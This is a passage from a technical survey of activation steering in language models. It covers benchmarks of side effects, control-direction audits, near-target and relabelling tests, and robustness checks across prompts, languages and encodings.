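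The rule needs a measured matrix, which the forecast is meant to make unnecessary. If somebody has already published a matrix for the model, a developer can use the averages to choose which behaviours to test and the forecast to guess which way they will move. She still has to run the tests, because the 10% of effects that the forecast flagged included only 18% to 23% of those that turned out to be largest.

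### Activation steering compared with prompting

*AxBench*, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025, compares activation steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts. A judge model rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 on how well it expresses the concept, how well it addresses the instruction and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

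That score covers only two side effects, relevance and fluency. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) kept both and added nine more, covering knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, strict instruction-following, truthfulness, social bias and refusals. Their suite, SteerScope, has 15 measures: one for expressing the concept, eleven for side effects, and three for how well a method works with less or different training data and in other languages. They tested 23 methods with it, including two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

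The table gives some of their results for the larger model on English instructions. Each figure is the change in score from the unsteered model, where scores range from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Gain in *AxBench*'s overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
| One fixed prompt for all concepts | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
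| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| Difference of averages | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A-PSR learns a direction at every layer and a gate that varies the steering strength from token to token. It scored best overall here, ahead of the prompt written for each concept. Training-free methods, such as the difference of averages, got much less of the concept into the reply and reduced its relevance more than A-PSR did.

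But when Yang and colleagues counted all eleven side effects, they found that any activation method that expressed a concept more than the prompt written for it also had a larger combined side effect, at any strength. Over the full set of concepts, for example, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.30 points, but the eleven measures worsened by an average of 12% of their ranges. A developer who needs the concept to appear very reliably may still prefer A-PSR despite its side effects. She can also adjust its strength, which is harder to do with a prompt.

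### What the combined score hides

To combine the side effects, Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its scale and then average the eleven results with equal weight:

combined side effect = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d₁₁)/11

Suppose one method lowers relevance from 1.9 to 1.1 and changes nothing else. Its loss on relevance is 0.8/2 = 0.4, so its combined side effect is 0.4/11, or about 0.036. A method that worsens every measure by 0.04 has a combined side effect of 0.04. The first method looks milder, although many of its replies no longer address the question. Improvements also count as negative losses, so a gain in truthfulness can cancel a loss in mathematics. This cannot happen with the squared measure that Siu and colleagues used.

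Weighting each measure equally also gives some kinds of harm more weight than others. Two of the eleven measures concern bias and come from the same set of questions, and two concern refusals. These four make up more than a third of the score, while mathematics makes up one eleventh.

Yang and colleagues tested how much this matters by drawing a million random sets of weights and checking how often there was still no alternative better than prompting on both concept expression and side effects.

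| How they drew the weights | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Every set of weights equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Concentrated on a few measures | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The result therefore doesn't depend on weighting the measures equally. For a developer who cares about only one or two measures, though, prompting lost its position in roughly one case in ten. The ranking of methods also varied by measure. In the larger model, the rankings by false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others, so she should check the individual scores that matter to her.

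Reweighting can't make up for missing measures. The eleven measures don't include sycophancy, even though social behaviours were among those that drifted most in *SteeringSafety*.

The task also favours prompting. A reply succeeds if it contains content related to a named concept, which a prompt can request directly. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, also wrote the prompts. Prompting may do worse on behaviours that are hard to describe in words. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model but only 48% of the way through the larger one, and another layer might suit some methods better. Finally, the comparison tests how well each method controls the model's output. A researcher who steers to learn what a direction does inside the model cannot use a prompt instead.

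### Methods that reduce drift

The simplest way to avoid some of the drift in these surveys is to reject settings that disturb ordinary text. By default, Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength whose average KL divergence on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1. Without this filter, steering was more effective on hallucination and refusal, but drift often more than doubled. The filter checks only the next-token probabilities at the end of the prompt, so it can miss changes that appear later in the reply.

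Conditional steering leaves most inputs alone. Before the model replies, the system compares the prompt's activations with a stored vector for the kind of prompt it should act on, and steers only if the two are similar enough, much like the dynamic guardrails in unlearning. On hallucination, conditional steering was usually the most effective of the three settings that Siu and colleagues compared, and it added little drift. It did worse on bias because bias prompts resembled the ordinary instructions used for calibration, so the system often steered when it shouldn't have. Even where the method worked on average, some large side effects remained, such as weaker refusals in Llama-3.1-8B.

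A third approach changes the edit itself. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, start from the observation that many different edits give an activation the same component along the target direction. Their method, COAST, looks for the edit that disturbs everything else least. It keeps the activation's length the same, fixes its cosine similarity with the target direction, and minimises

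damage = (h' − h)ᵀ Σ (h' − h)

where h is the original activation, h' is the edited one and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over a sample of general text. The matrix Σ makes a change expensive along directions in which ordinary activations are large, and cheap along directions the model seldom uses.

Suppose h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), the target direction is (1, 0, 0) and the desired similarity is 0.6. Rotating h straight towards the target gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). The point (0.6, 0.32, 0.73) has the same length and similarity, up to rounding. Suppose the penalty on a squared change is nine times as large for the third coordinate as for the second. Ignoring the first coordinate, which changes equally in both edits, the total penalty is about 0.24 for the first edit and 0.12 for the second. COAST would therefore choose something close to the second edit.

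Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, measuring success by changes in refusal. At equal success, its accuracy on six benchmarks was up to 20% better than that of plain addition. But a simple rotation that ignores Σ did almost as well. Averaged over all strengths, its accuracy differed from COAST's by at most 0.33 points, and each method was more accurate on two of the models. Differences this small mean little because each benchmark had only 100 questions. Most of the improvement over plain addition seems to come from keeping the activation's length constant, which both methods do.

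Nguyen and colleagues also report that their damage measure has a strong negative correlation with accuracy (below −0.9 on each of the six benchmarks in one model). However, their data points span many steering strengths, and stronger steering both increases damage and lowers accuracy. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the measure can be used to pick the safer of two edits that steer equally well.

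The choice of text for Σ matters for the same reason as the choice of a retain set. A direction that the model uses only for rare warnings will have small average activations in general text, so COAST will penalise changes to it only lightly. To address this, Nguyen and colleagues let users weight particular features more heavily or compute Σ from text in their own field, but users have to know what needs protecting.

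### How far to trust the judges

Language models did much of the scoring in these surveys because there were hundreds of thousands of replies, too many for people to read. *AxBench* checked its judge, GPT-4o-mini, against five people who each rated 30 steered replies. Yang and colleagues, who used the same judge and instructions, report that its ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.58, and that the human ratings correlated with one another at 0.57.

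The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither level of agreement is high. The ranking of methods can still be sound if the judge's errors are random, because they largely cancel in an average over thousands of replies. Systematic errors would remain in the average. For example, if the judge consistently scores a confident tone as expertise, a direction that makes the model sound confident will seem to make it more expert. The human check also covered only six methods on one model, and newer methods may fail in ways it did not include.

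For the cross-effect matrix, Ong and colleagues had a second language model, from a different family, rescore part of the data as a judge. The two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.93, so the results are unlikely to depend on one model's quirks, but both models may share a bias that people don't have.

The comparison with human ratings was much weaker. One author, without seeing the judge's scores, corrected ratings that a language model had drafted for 20 replies on each of 15 behaviours. Ong and colleagues required a rank correlation of at least 0.70, which the judge reached on four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for novices and use of analogies. Its correlations on the other eleven were lower, down to 0.30. Correlations based on 20 replies are imprecise, but the human ratings do not adequately support the judge's scores for most of the tested behaviours.

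The forecast depends on the same judge, because the probes were trained on its scores. A forecast with the right sign correctly predicts whether the judge's rating will rise or fall, but a person might not notice the same change in the reply. The evidence is firmer where scoring needs no judge. SteerScope's tests of mathematics, general knowledge and strict instruction-following compare the model's answers with a key or check them with a program. Here too, steering the model harder to express a concept generally lowered its scores more.

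## Comparison with control directions and near-target tasks

Surveys of side effects measure how much steering changes, but they don't show why the intended behaviour changed. Suppose a researcher adds a direction for honesty and the model admits more mistakes. The direction may have worked through the model's representation of honesty. But any disturbance of that size might have done the same, or the direction might only have made the word "No" more likely. She can test the first alternative by repeating the experiment with control directions, and the second by using tasks so close to the target that a crude edit would damage them.

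### Why equal length is not an equal dose

Researchers usually give control directions the same length as the steering vector. But a model can be much more sensitive to one direction than to another, so two vectors of equal length can disturb its output by very different amounts. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match directions by off-target drift instead. They define the drift κ as the average KL divergence between the original and steered next-token probabilities on neutral prompts, measured over 16 tokens. For a direction v added at a small strength c,

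κ ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sensitive the output distribution is to changes in the activation. The number vᵀFv is the sensitivity along v.

This follows from expanding the change in a token's log-probability to second order, as c(g·v) + ½c²(vᵀHv), where g and H are the log-probability's first and second derivatives. The KL divergence is minus the average of this change, with each token weighted by its original probability. The first term averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1. That leaves −½c²vᵀE[H]v, which equals ½c²vᵀFv because F = −E[H]. In a single context, vᵀFv is the square of what Shafran and Geva call capacity, so the result is their approximation averaged over neutral prompts.

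Solving for the strength gives c = √(2κ/vᵀFv). Suppose the budget is κ = 0.1 and two directions of equal length have sensitivities of 1 and 4:

| | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, vᵀFv | 1 | 4 |
| Strength that gives κ = 0.1 | 0.447 | 0.224 |
| Drift if both have strength 0.447 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Suppose also that each direction raises an honesty score by 3 points per unit of strength. At strength 0.447, both raise it by 1.34 points and look equally good, although the second causes four times the drift. When the second direction's strength is lowered to match the first's drift, it raises the score by only 0.67 points. Matching the drift therefore shows how much intended change each direction produces for the same disturbance.

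The formula holds only for small steps, so Luo and colleagues measured the drift each direction caused and searched for the strength that put that drift between 0.09 and 0.11. They searched using only the neutral prompts, without looking at the behaviour they wanted to change. The match still depends on which neutral prompts they chose, just as a retain set shows drift only on the questions it contains.

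### An audit with 960 control directions

Luo and colleagues audited a direction meant to make Qwen3-14B stick to the truth instead of agreeing with a mistaken user. They built it at layer 28 from the average difference between paired examples. They measured how far it moved the logits towards the intended answer on 128 forced-choice questions.

They compared it with 320 directions from each of three families. Random directions can point anywhere in activation space. Main-subspace directions are random mixtures of the eight directions along which activations vary most. To make each sign-scrambled direction, they took the activation differences from the original pairs, reversed each one with probability one half, and averaged the results. This keeps the texts and the method but is meant to break the link with the concept.

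| Control family | 95th percentile of effects | Controls that beat the real direction | Adjusted p | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 to the real direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | .0093 | 0% |
| Main subspace | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | .0093 | 7.8% |
| Sign-scrambled | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | .0156 | 25.3% |

The real direction had an average effect of 4.23. Luo and colleagues had set a threshold of .01 in advance, so the real direction passed against the first two families of controls and failed against the third. Each p-value depends on how many controls had a larger effect than the real direction. With four such controls, p is (4 + 1)/(320 + 1) = .0156, and with none it is 1/321 = .0031. The Holm correction for testing three families triples the smallest p-value but leaves the largest unchanged.

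Random directions that caused the same drift also improved the score, by 1.12 on average, or about a quarter of the real direction's effect. A researcher who compared the steered model only with the unsteered one would have attributed the whole effect to the concept.

Steering also moved the model away from the intended answer on some questions, which the average does not show. Luo and colleagues looked at the seventh-lowest of the 128 effects, which is close to the fifth percentile. It was −1.50, so the model moved away by 1.5 or more on at least seven questions. On this measure, the direction did not significantly outperform any of the three families of control directions, with adjusted p-values from .79 to .97. About 97% of random directions did at least as well.

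That comparison is harsh, because a direction that barely moves any score will also have small losses. Luo and colleagues also warn that they never calibrated how often a good direction would pass this part of the test. Even without the comparison, the loss of 1.50 shows that a direction with a large average benefit made some answers worse.

### Why scrambled controls resemble the original

Suppose each of 100 pairs gives a difference with 3 units along a shared direction and 4 units along a perpendicular direction of its own, for a total length of 5. Ordinary averaging keeps the 3 shared units and cancels most of the rest. If a coin toss sets the sign of each difference before averaging, most of the shared part cancels too, but some usually remains because heads and tails rarely balance exactly. A typical scrambled average keeps about 0.3 units along the shared direction and 0.4 elsewhere,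 for a total length of 0.5. Its cosine with the shared direction is therefore typically about 0.6 in size, with either sign.

Scrambling has made the vector much shorter, but matching the drift scales it back up. Using more pairs doesn't help, because the ratio between the two parts stays the same. With 10,000 pairs, they would shrink to 0.03 and 0.04.

Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage and estimate its typical size as

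A = rms(dᵢ·u) / rms(‖dᵢ‖)

where dᵢ is the difference for pair i, u is the real direction scaled to length 1, and rms is the root mean square over pairs. In the example, A is 3/5 = 0.6. For the audited direction, A was 0.606 and the actual standard deviation of the cosines was 0.577, compared with 0.014 for random directions. Across 21 combinations of model, layer and behaviour, the standard deviation ranged from 0.44 to 0.92 and A predicted it closely (correlation 0.98). All 21 came from two related series of Qwen models, so other models may show less leakage.

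All four scrambled directions that beat the real one were close to it, with cosines between 0.80 and 0.93. When Luo and colleagues grouped all 960 controls by cosine, the effect rose quickly and then levelled off:

| Average cosine with the real direction | Average effect | Share of the real direction's effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.88 | −3.40 | −80% |
| 0.00 | 1.23 | 29% |
| 0.30 | 3.07 | 73% |
| 0.49 | 3.60 | 85% |
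| 0.90 | 4.13 | 97% |

A direction with a cosine of 0.30 to the real direction is about 73 degrees away from it, yet it produced almost three-quarters of the effect. A larger effect than random directions produce is therefore good evidence against a generic disturbance, but it does little to show that the researcher has found the one direction that matters. These figures cover one behaviour at one layer, and the groups mix families that differ in more than their cosines.

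The p-value of .0156 is valid despite the leakage. The test assumes that, if the concept made no difference, either member of a pair could equally well have been the positive example. Near copies of the real direction therefore belong among the possible outcomes, just as a fair coin sometimes gives nearly all heads. But the leakage makes the test's failure weak evidence against a link to the concept, because only near copies of the real direction matched it.

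Even a pass on this test could not have shown whether truthfulness or the answers' first words produced the effect. In the pairs used to build the direction, every positive answer began with "No" and every negative answer with "Yes", so scrambling breaks the link with both truthfulness and those words.

### Whether anything can pass

A failure means little if the test is too strict for any direction to pass. Luo and colleagues therefore ran the full test on two other behaviours, using 512 items and 999 controls per family. One direction made the model continue English text in French, and the other made its text less toxic. To pass, a direction had to beat all three families on both the average effect and the 26th-lowest effect.

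| Model | Behaviour | Average effect | 26th-lowest effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | French | 12.5 | 7.17 | Pass |
| Qwen3-14B | Less toxic text | 1.12 | −0.29 | Fail |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | French | 1.23 | 0.53 | Pass |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Less toxic text | 2.65 | 0.61 | Pass |

The French directions show that the test can be passed, including the part about the worst-affected items, which makes the failures more informative. However, none of the three passes held when Luo and colleagues allowed for small departures from the coin-toss assumption, using a sensitivity parameter of Γ = 1.10. In the usual form of this analysis, that value lets the odds of heads differ from even by up to 10%.

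The passes also don't show that the earlier audit could have succeeded. It had a quarter as many items, and its scrambled controls set each pair's sign by an independent coin toss. The later controls used exactly eight pluses and eight minuses in each block of 16 pairs, which cancels anything all 16 share equally. In another calibration, Luo and colleagues built directions with known alignment to the gradient of the score (the direction that raises it fastest). With a looser pass rule and fewer controls, the test detected directions with a cosine of 0.20 but missed those at 0.15. The real direction's cosine was about 0.15, so the original audit may have been too weak to detect it.

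### Testing behaviours close to the target

Control directions can show that an effect needs a particular kind of direction, but the effect may still be broader than the researcher thinks. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) distinguish general specificity (preserving unrelated abilities) from control specificity (preserving behaviours closely related to the target). Of the 12 earlier works they reviewed, only one fully tested related behaviours, and another partly did.

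One of their examples is steering a model to rely on a supplied document when it contradicts what the model learned in training. A mathematics test would measure general specificity, but factual questions with no document are a closer test because they would show whether the edit had also made the model rely less on its own knowledge. In their experiments, steering largely preserved related behaviours on ordinary inputs, but it could weaken safeguards on other kinds of input.

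The truthfulness direction in *SteerCheck* has an equally close near-target task, which is agreeing with users who are right. A model that corrects mistaken users should also do this. Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one with a mistaken user and one with a correct user, and scored two models in two ways. All four combinations of model and score improved when the user was wrong. In three of them, the score fell when the user was right, which suggests that steering made the model oppose the user regardless of the facts. In the fourth, accuracy with mistaken users fell from 79.7% to 78.1% although the underlying score rose.

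Results differed for free-form answers, where human raters found that steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to mistaken users, with no loss for users who were right. Qwen's gain of 1.6 points was not significant. A researcher who used only one scoring method could have drawn the wrong conclusion about either model.

### Cross-Rule Transfer

The neighbouring task should use the same answers as the target, as an apparent repair of logical reasoning shows. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct pairs of statements and asked whether the second followed from the first or contradicted it. The model almost always answered "entailment", so it was nearly perfect on rules such as "Alice is a friend of Bob, so Bob is a friend of Alice" but scored zero on rules where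 the benchmark expects "contradiction", such as "Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice".

Researchers computed a direction from the difference between successes and failures, and added it at layer 13 of 16. Accuracy on the failing rules rose from zero to 100%. Accuracy on the rules the model already handled could not have changed, because the researchers steered only the questions from the failing rules. Testing unrelated tasks would not have revealed a side effect on the other rules either, because a trivia question never calls for the answer "contradiction".

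Their Cross-Rule Transfer audit has four steps:

1. Find rules on which the unsteered model scores at least 95%.
2. Steer the model on every question from those rules.
3. Measure the loss of accuracy and count how often the target label replaces a correct answer.
4. If accuracy collapses and the errors are mostly the target label, treat the edit as an output bias.

Steering reduced accuracy from 99.6% to 40.4% on 500 questions whose correct answer was "entailment". In all 298 errors, the model answered "contradiction". General damage would probably have produced a wider mix of errors, including unreadable answers.

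Yuan and Vlachos also tried adding a constant to the logit of the target label, which involves no reasoning. When they applied it only to the failing rules, it also reached 100%. Steering only the final label worked equally well, but steering only the reasoning before it corrected nothing. This is probably their best evidence that the direction changed the answer without changing how the model reached it.

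Random vectors of the same length did not change the answers, so the direction looked specific by comparison, and it was specific to a label. A direction built from scrambled success and failure labels also "repaired" every failing question. Alignment leakage may explain this, since the scrambled vector may have kept a small component along the label direction, which rescaling then enlarged.

The study has two weaknesses. Yuan and Vlachos write that no edit strength corrects the failing rules without damaging the others, but their table shows 100% accuracy on the benchmark at strengths from 0.25 to 1.0 and a collapse only at 1.5, the strength they chose. If the table is right, a weaker edit might have passed the audit. The main result also comes from one small model, because the other model they audited answered only 45% of the "entailment" questions correctly before any edit.

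Yuan and Vlachos use a check similar to step 4 but draw too strong a conclusion from it. They classify an edit as a genuine repair if accuracy stays above 95%. That result would rule out a strong bias towards one label, but an edit too weak to have any effect would also produce it.

### Relabelling the answers

Another shortcut is possible in multiple-choice tests, where a direction can encode the letter of the right answer rather than its content. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, test for this by keeping the direction fixed and changing what the letters stand for, a method they call Cross-Encoding Steering Evaluation.

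Their main data came from NormBank, which labels behaviour in context as taboo, normal or expected. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of the chef and taboo for the engineer. When they built the directions, A stood for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, so a direction from taboo to expected should raise C relative to A.

Now suppose A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. A direction that follows the meaning should raise A relative to B, while one that follows the letters should still raise C relative to A. The table gives the average effects in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, after subtracting the effects of random directions of the same length. An effect of 3 multiplies the relative odds of the two answers by about 20.

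| Meanings of A, B and C | Effect on the original letters | Effect on the intended meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Under every new labelling, the steering effect followed the letters rather than their meanings. The original test could not have shown this because it used only one pairing of letters and meanings. Each of the last three labellings leaves one letter with its old meaning. When A still means taboo, for instance, a push away from A looks like a push away from taboo. The second and third rows are the cleanest test because every letter changes its meaning. In both, the effect on the intended meaning was slightly negative.

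Gao and colleagues then reordered the options and replaced the letters with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect weakened but still followed the position in the alphabet or number sequence (so C became Z or 3) more than the row on the page. Qwen was an exception in this larger test, as its effect on the intended meaning was the larger one.

They also located the part of the steering vector responsible for its effect on the choice of letter. For each model, they found between 4 and 16 directions to which that choice was most sensitive. The part of the steering vector within the subspace spanned by these directions contained 15.4% of its squared length and kept 96.3% of the effect, while the remainder kept only 1%. Scaling the remainder up to the original vector's length made almost no difference, so its reduced length does not explain its weak effect.

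Removing the letters from the vector's construction didn't produce a better direction. When Gao and colleagues built the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the model had seen any options, its effect on the letters fell by 98%, but its already small effect on the intended meanings also shrank.

Results differed on other datasets. On MNLI, a set of questions about whether one sentence implies another, three models followed the letters and Qwen followed the meanings. On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect followed the meanings under all five new labellings. That experiment used different layers and a different strength, so we can't tell whether the task caused the difference.

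A multiple-choice test can also miss a real effect. Gao and colleagues reran published directions on two Llama-2 models. The sycophancy direction lowered the multiple-choice score by 0.48 but made open-ended replies 1.11 points more sycophantic on a scale from 0 to 10.

### Giving the right vectors to the wrong words

Random vectors can be too mild a control when an experiment uses many vectors at once. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, where they studied QwQ-32B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning. They gave it block-stacking puzzles with renamed actions, so that "attack" might mean "pick up". Over thousands of tokens, the model's activations for "attack" became more like its activations for other words with the same role in the puzzle.

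To test whether the model used these new representations, they subtracted each action's vector wherever its word appeared between tokens 2,000 and 4,000. As a control, they subtracted the same vectors from the wrong words, for example the vector for "stack" from the word for "pick up". This shuffled control keeps the vectors' sizes and typical directions and breaks only the match between vector and word. Subtracting the correct vectors lowered accuracy more than the shuffled control, by 2.9 points when the edit ended at layer 30 and 2.3 points when it ended at layer 20. This difference is small, but generic disruption doesn't easily explain it.

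The opposite experiment gave less clear results. Mixing late representations into an earlier part of the reasoning raised accuracy by 1.6 to 1.8 points at layer 20, while random vectors lowered it by 0.4 points. But in a smaller set of runs, shuffled vectors helped about as much as the correct ones from about layer 30 onwards. At those layers, some of the benefit may come from something all the action vectors share, a possibility that a comparison with random vectors alone would not have revealed.

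### What each control excludes

| Control | Alternative explanation that a pass excludes |
|---|---|
| Random directions with the same drift | Any disturbance of this size would have the effect |
| Main-subspace directions with the same drift | Any push along the main directions of variation would have it |
| Sign-scrambled directions | The texts and method would produce it whichever member of each pair counted as positive |
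| Correct vectors on the wrong words | Realistic vectors have the effect wherever the researcher puts them |
| Worst-affected items | A good average conceals large losses on some inputs |
| Users who are right as well as wrong | The model has learned to contradict people |
| Rules the model already handles, with the same possible answers | The direction favours one answer regardless of the question |
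| A constant added to the answer's logit | Steering achieves no more than making that answer likelier |
| Relabelled options | The direction follows a letter or number |
| A behaviour known to respond to steering | The test is too strict for any direction to pass |

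## Stress tests under changed prompts, languages and conversations

Control directions help explain why steering worked on the prompts in an experiment. After deployment, users will write other prompts, in other languages and over many turns, and the developer can't recalibrate the steering strength for each one. She needs to know whether the intended effect persists when the input changes and whether off-target drift grows. For example, a formality direction built from English text might still make Korean replies formal but also make them stray from the question.

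To find out, she needs four runs: with and without steering, on the original inputs and on the changed ones. If U and S are the unsteered and steered scores on the original inputs, and U′ and S′ are the scores on the changed ones, the share of the effect that survives is

(S′ − U′)/(S − U)

Suppose steering raises the share of formal replies from 40% to 80% in English and from 60% to 80% in Korean. The steered scores are identical, but the effect is 40 percentage points in English and only 20 in Korean. Subtracting the unsteered score from the steered score for relevance or accuracy in each language shows whether drift is also larger in Korean.

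### One strength for every test

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested how well steering survives when nobody retunes it. They chose one layer for each model and one strength for each combination of model and method, using held-out questions, and kept both fixed in every later test. All questions were multiple-choice. Each combination then faced three gates:

| Gate | Requirement |
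|---|---|
| Control, on the original questions | The target answer has an average probability of at least 0.70, which is at least 0.15 higher than without steering. Accuracy rises by at least 5 points, and the variance across questions is at most 0.02. |
| Capability, on the original benchmarks | Average accuracy on four general benchmarks falls by at most 2 points. |
| Robustness, on changed inputs | The lowest retention ratio is at least 0.80. |

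The retention ratio is the average probability of the target answer under the changed condition divided by its average probability on the original questions.

Ding and colleagues tested all six changes only for refusal, on four models and two steering methods. The methods were Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), which uses a difference of averages, and ITI, which uses a probe's weights. The table gives the range of retention ratios across the eight model-method pairs.

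| Change | Retention ratio |
|---|---|
| Building the vector from 10% of the examples | 0.98 to 1.04 |
| Labelling the options 1 and 2 instead of A and B | 0.92 to 1.05 |
| Presenting the question as part of an official evaluation | 0.92 to 1.17 |
| Translating the question into Chinese | 0.85 to 1.03 |
| Adding a rule, such as always taking the side of humans | 0.77 to 1.03 |
| Encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols | 0.64 to 0.83 |

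None of the eight method-model pairs passed the first gate, so none passed all three. CAA on Gemma-7B passed the other two. CAA on the other three models passed only the capability gate, and ITI failed every gate on every model.

Some of these failures depend on how Ding and colleagues set up the test. Their formal rule is to use the steering strength that gives the most control, regardless of capability, so ITI might have passed the capability gate at a lower strength. The control gate is also hard to pass for a behaviour the model already shows. Llama-2-7B gave the refusing answer an average probability of 0.65 without steering, so steering had to raise it to 0.80 to pass.

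Only one of the eight pairs passed the robustness gate, but seven would have passed without the test on encoded questions.

### What a retention ratio of 0.66 means

With CAA on Llama-2-7B, the average probability of the refusing answer fell from 0.77 on the original questions to 0.51 on the encoded ones. Each question has two options, so guessing would score 0.50. The score therefore fell from 0.27 above chance to 0.01 above it, and only 4% of the effect remained. The raw ratio of 0.51/0.77, or 0.66, overstates how much survived because it includes the score expected from guessing.

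The result tables for the changed inputs list only steered models, so they don't show how much of the steering effect survived. On the original questions, steering added 0.12 to the unsteered score of 0.65. On the encoded questions, the steered model scored 0.51, so steering added only 0.01 if the unsteered model would have scored 0.50, but the full 0.12 if it would have scored 0.39. The first case seems more likely, because all eight pairs scored between 0.46 and 0.51 on the encoded questions, as they would if the models couldn't read them.

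In that case, the test shows that the encoding confused the models, but it is weak evidence about steering. The activations fit this explanation. With ITI on Llama-2-13B, steering shifted the activations more on encoded questions, and the shift varied less between questions. The vector was still acting on the model, but the probability of the refusing answer fell from 0.75 to 0.49.

The ratio also favours weak steering, because a method that starts at 0.625 or lower can fall to chance (0.50) and still keep 80% of its score. CAA on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate although its score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, below chance. Such methods still fail overall because the control gate requires a starting score of at least 0.70, so a method that passes both gates must stay at 0.56 or above.

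Without an unsteered run for comparison, steering can also look more effective than it is. The text about an official evaluation raised the refusal score of Llama-2-13B with CAA from 0.75 to 0.86, but it may have made refusal more likely even without the vector. The added rule is even harder to interpret, because an instruction to side with humans can change which answer a cooperative model should give.

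*FaithSteer-BENCH* is therefore more useful for its design than for its conclusions. Its language models date from 2023 and 2024, and its questions test which of two letters a model chooses, not what it writes. Refusal accuracy came in steps of 0.02, which suggests that it was measured on only about 50 questions. The hallucination results are also doubtful, because Llama-2-7B's clean scores for hallucination are identical to those for accepting correction, both without steering and under all four steering methods. This looks like a copying error.

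### Steering across languages

Ding and colleagues measured capability only on the original inputs, so their benchmark cannot show whether drift grows when the input changes. Yang and colleagues measured this in SteerScope by switching from English to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They chose a single steering strength for each method from its English results and compared steered replies with unsteered replies in the same language. The table gives some of their results for Gemma-2-2B, as changes in score on a scale from 0 to 2. Each cell gives the English figure first, then the average for the other four languages.

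| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Overall gain retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 → 1.03 | 0.11 → 0.20 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 100% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 → 1.34 | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.07 → 0.05 | 92% |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 → 0.80 | 0.34 → 0.72 | 0.16 → 0.45 | 57% |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 → 0.31 | 0.27 → 0.61 | 0.26 → 0.58 | 46% |
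| FLAS | 1.06 → 0.47 | 0.67 → 0.57 | 0.15 → 0.28 | 43% |

HyperSteer and FLAS both use a second network to turn a description of the concept into an intervention. With either HyperSteer or the difference of averages, the concept appeared as strongly in the other languages as in English, but steering reduced relevance more than twice as much. An evaluator who checked only for the concept would have missed this added loss. FLAS's effect on the concept fell by more than half in the other languages.

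Thirteen methods worked well enough in English to compare. Relevance fell more in the other languages than in English for 11 of them, and fluency fell more for 9. Nine of the 13 were activation methods, and seven of these had larger losses in the other languages on each measure. The other four used prompting or fine-tuning. Some of the differences were tiny. For example, one fine-tuning method counts among the 11 because its loss of relevance grew by 0.001.

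The larger Gemma-2-9B showed the same pattern. Relevance fell more in the other languages for 14 of 15 methods, and fluency fell more for 10 of 15. The difference-of-averages method did better on this model, retaining 88% of its overall gain.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose each steering strength on the same English prompts they used for the comparison. This probably inflates the English scores, which lowers the share retained elsewhere. It explains the largest changes, such as the doubled loss of relevance, less convincingly. The averages also hide differences among the four languages, so a developer with mostly Korean users still needs to test in Korean.

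### Inputs that respond in the wrong direction

Steering can fail on some inputs even when the prompt format and language stay the same. Tan, Chanin and colleagues drew early attention to this in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), which tested two models on 40 sets of questions. For each question, they steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the logit difference between the target answer and the other answer as a function of strength. A negative slope means steering towards the behaviour made it less likely. In several sets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes.

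Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that steering Llama-2-7B moved about a third of its answers the wrong way. The share ranged from 3% to 50% across 36 behaviours. The average effect was still positive, so reporting only the average would have hidden these reversals.

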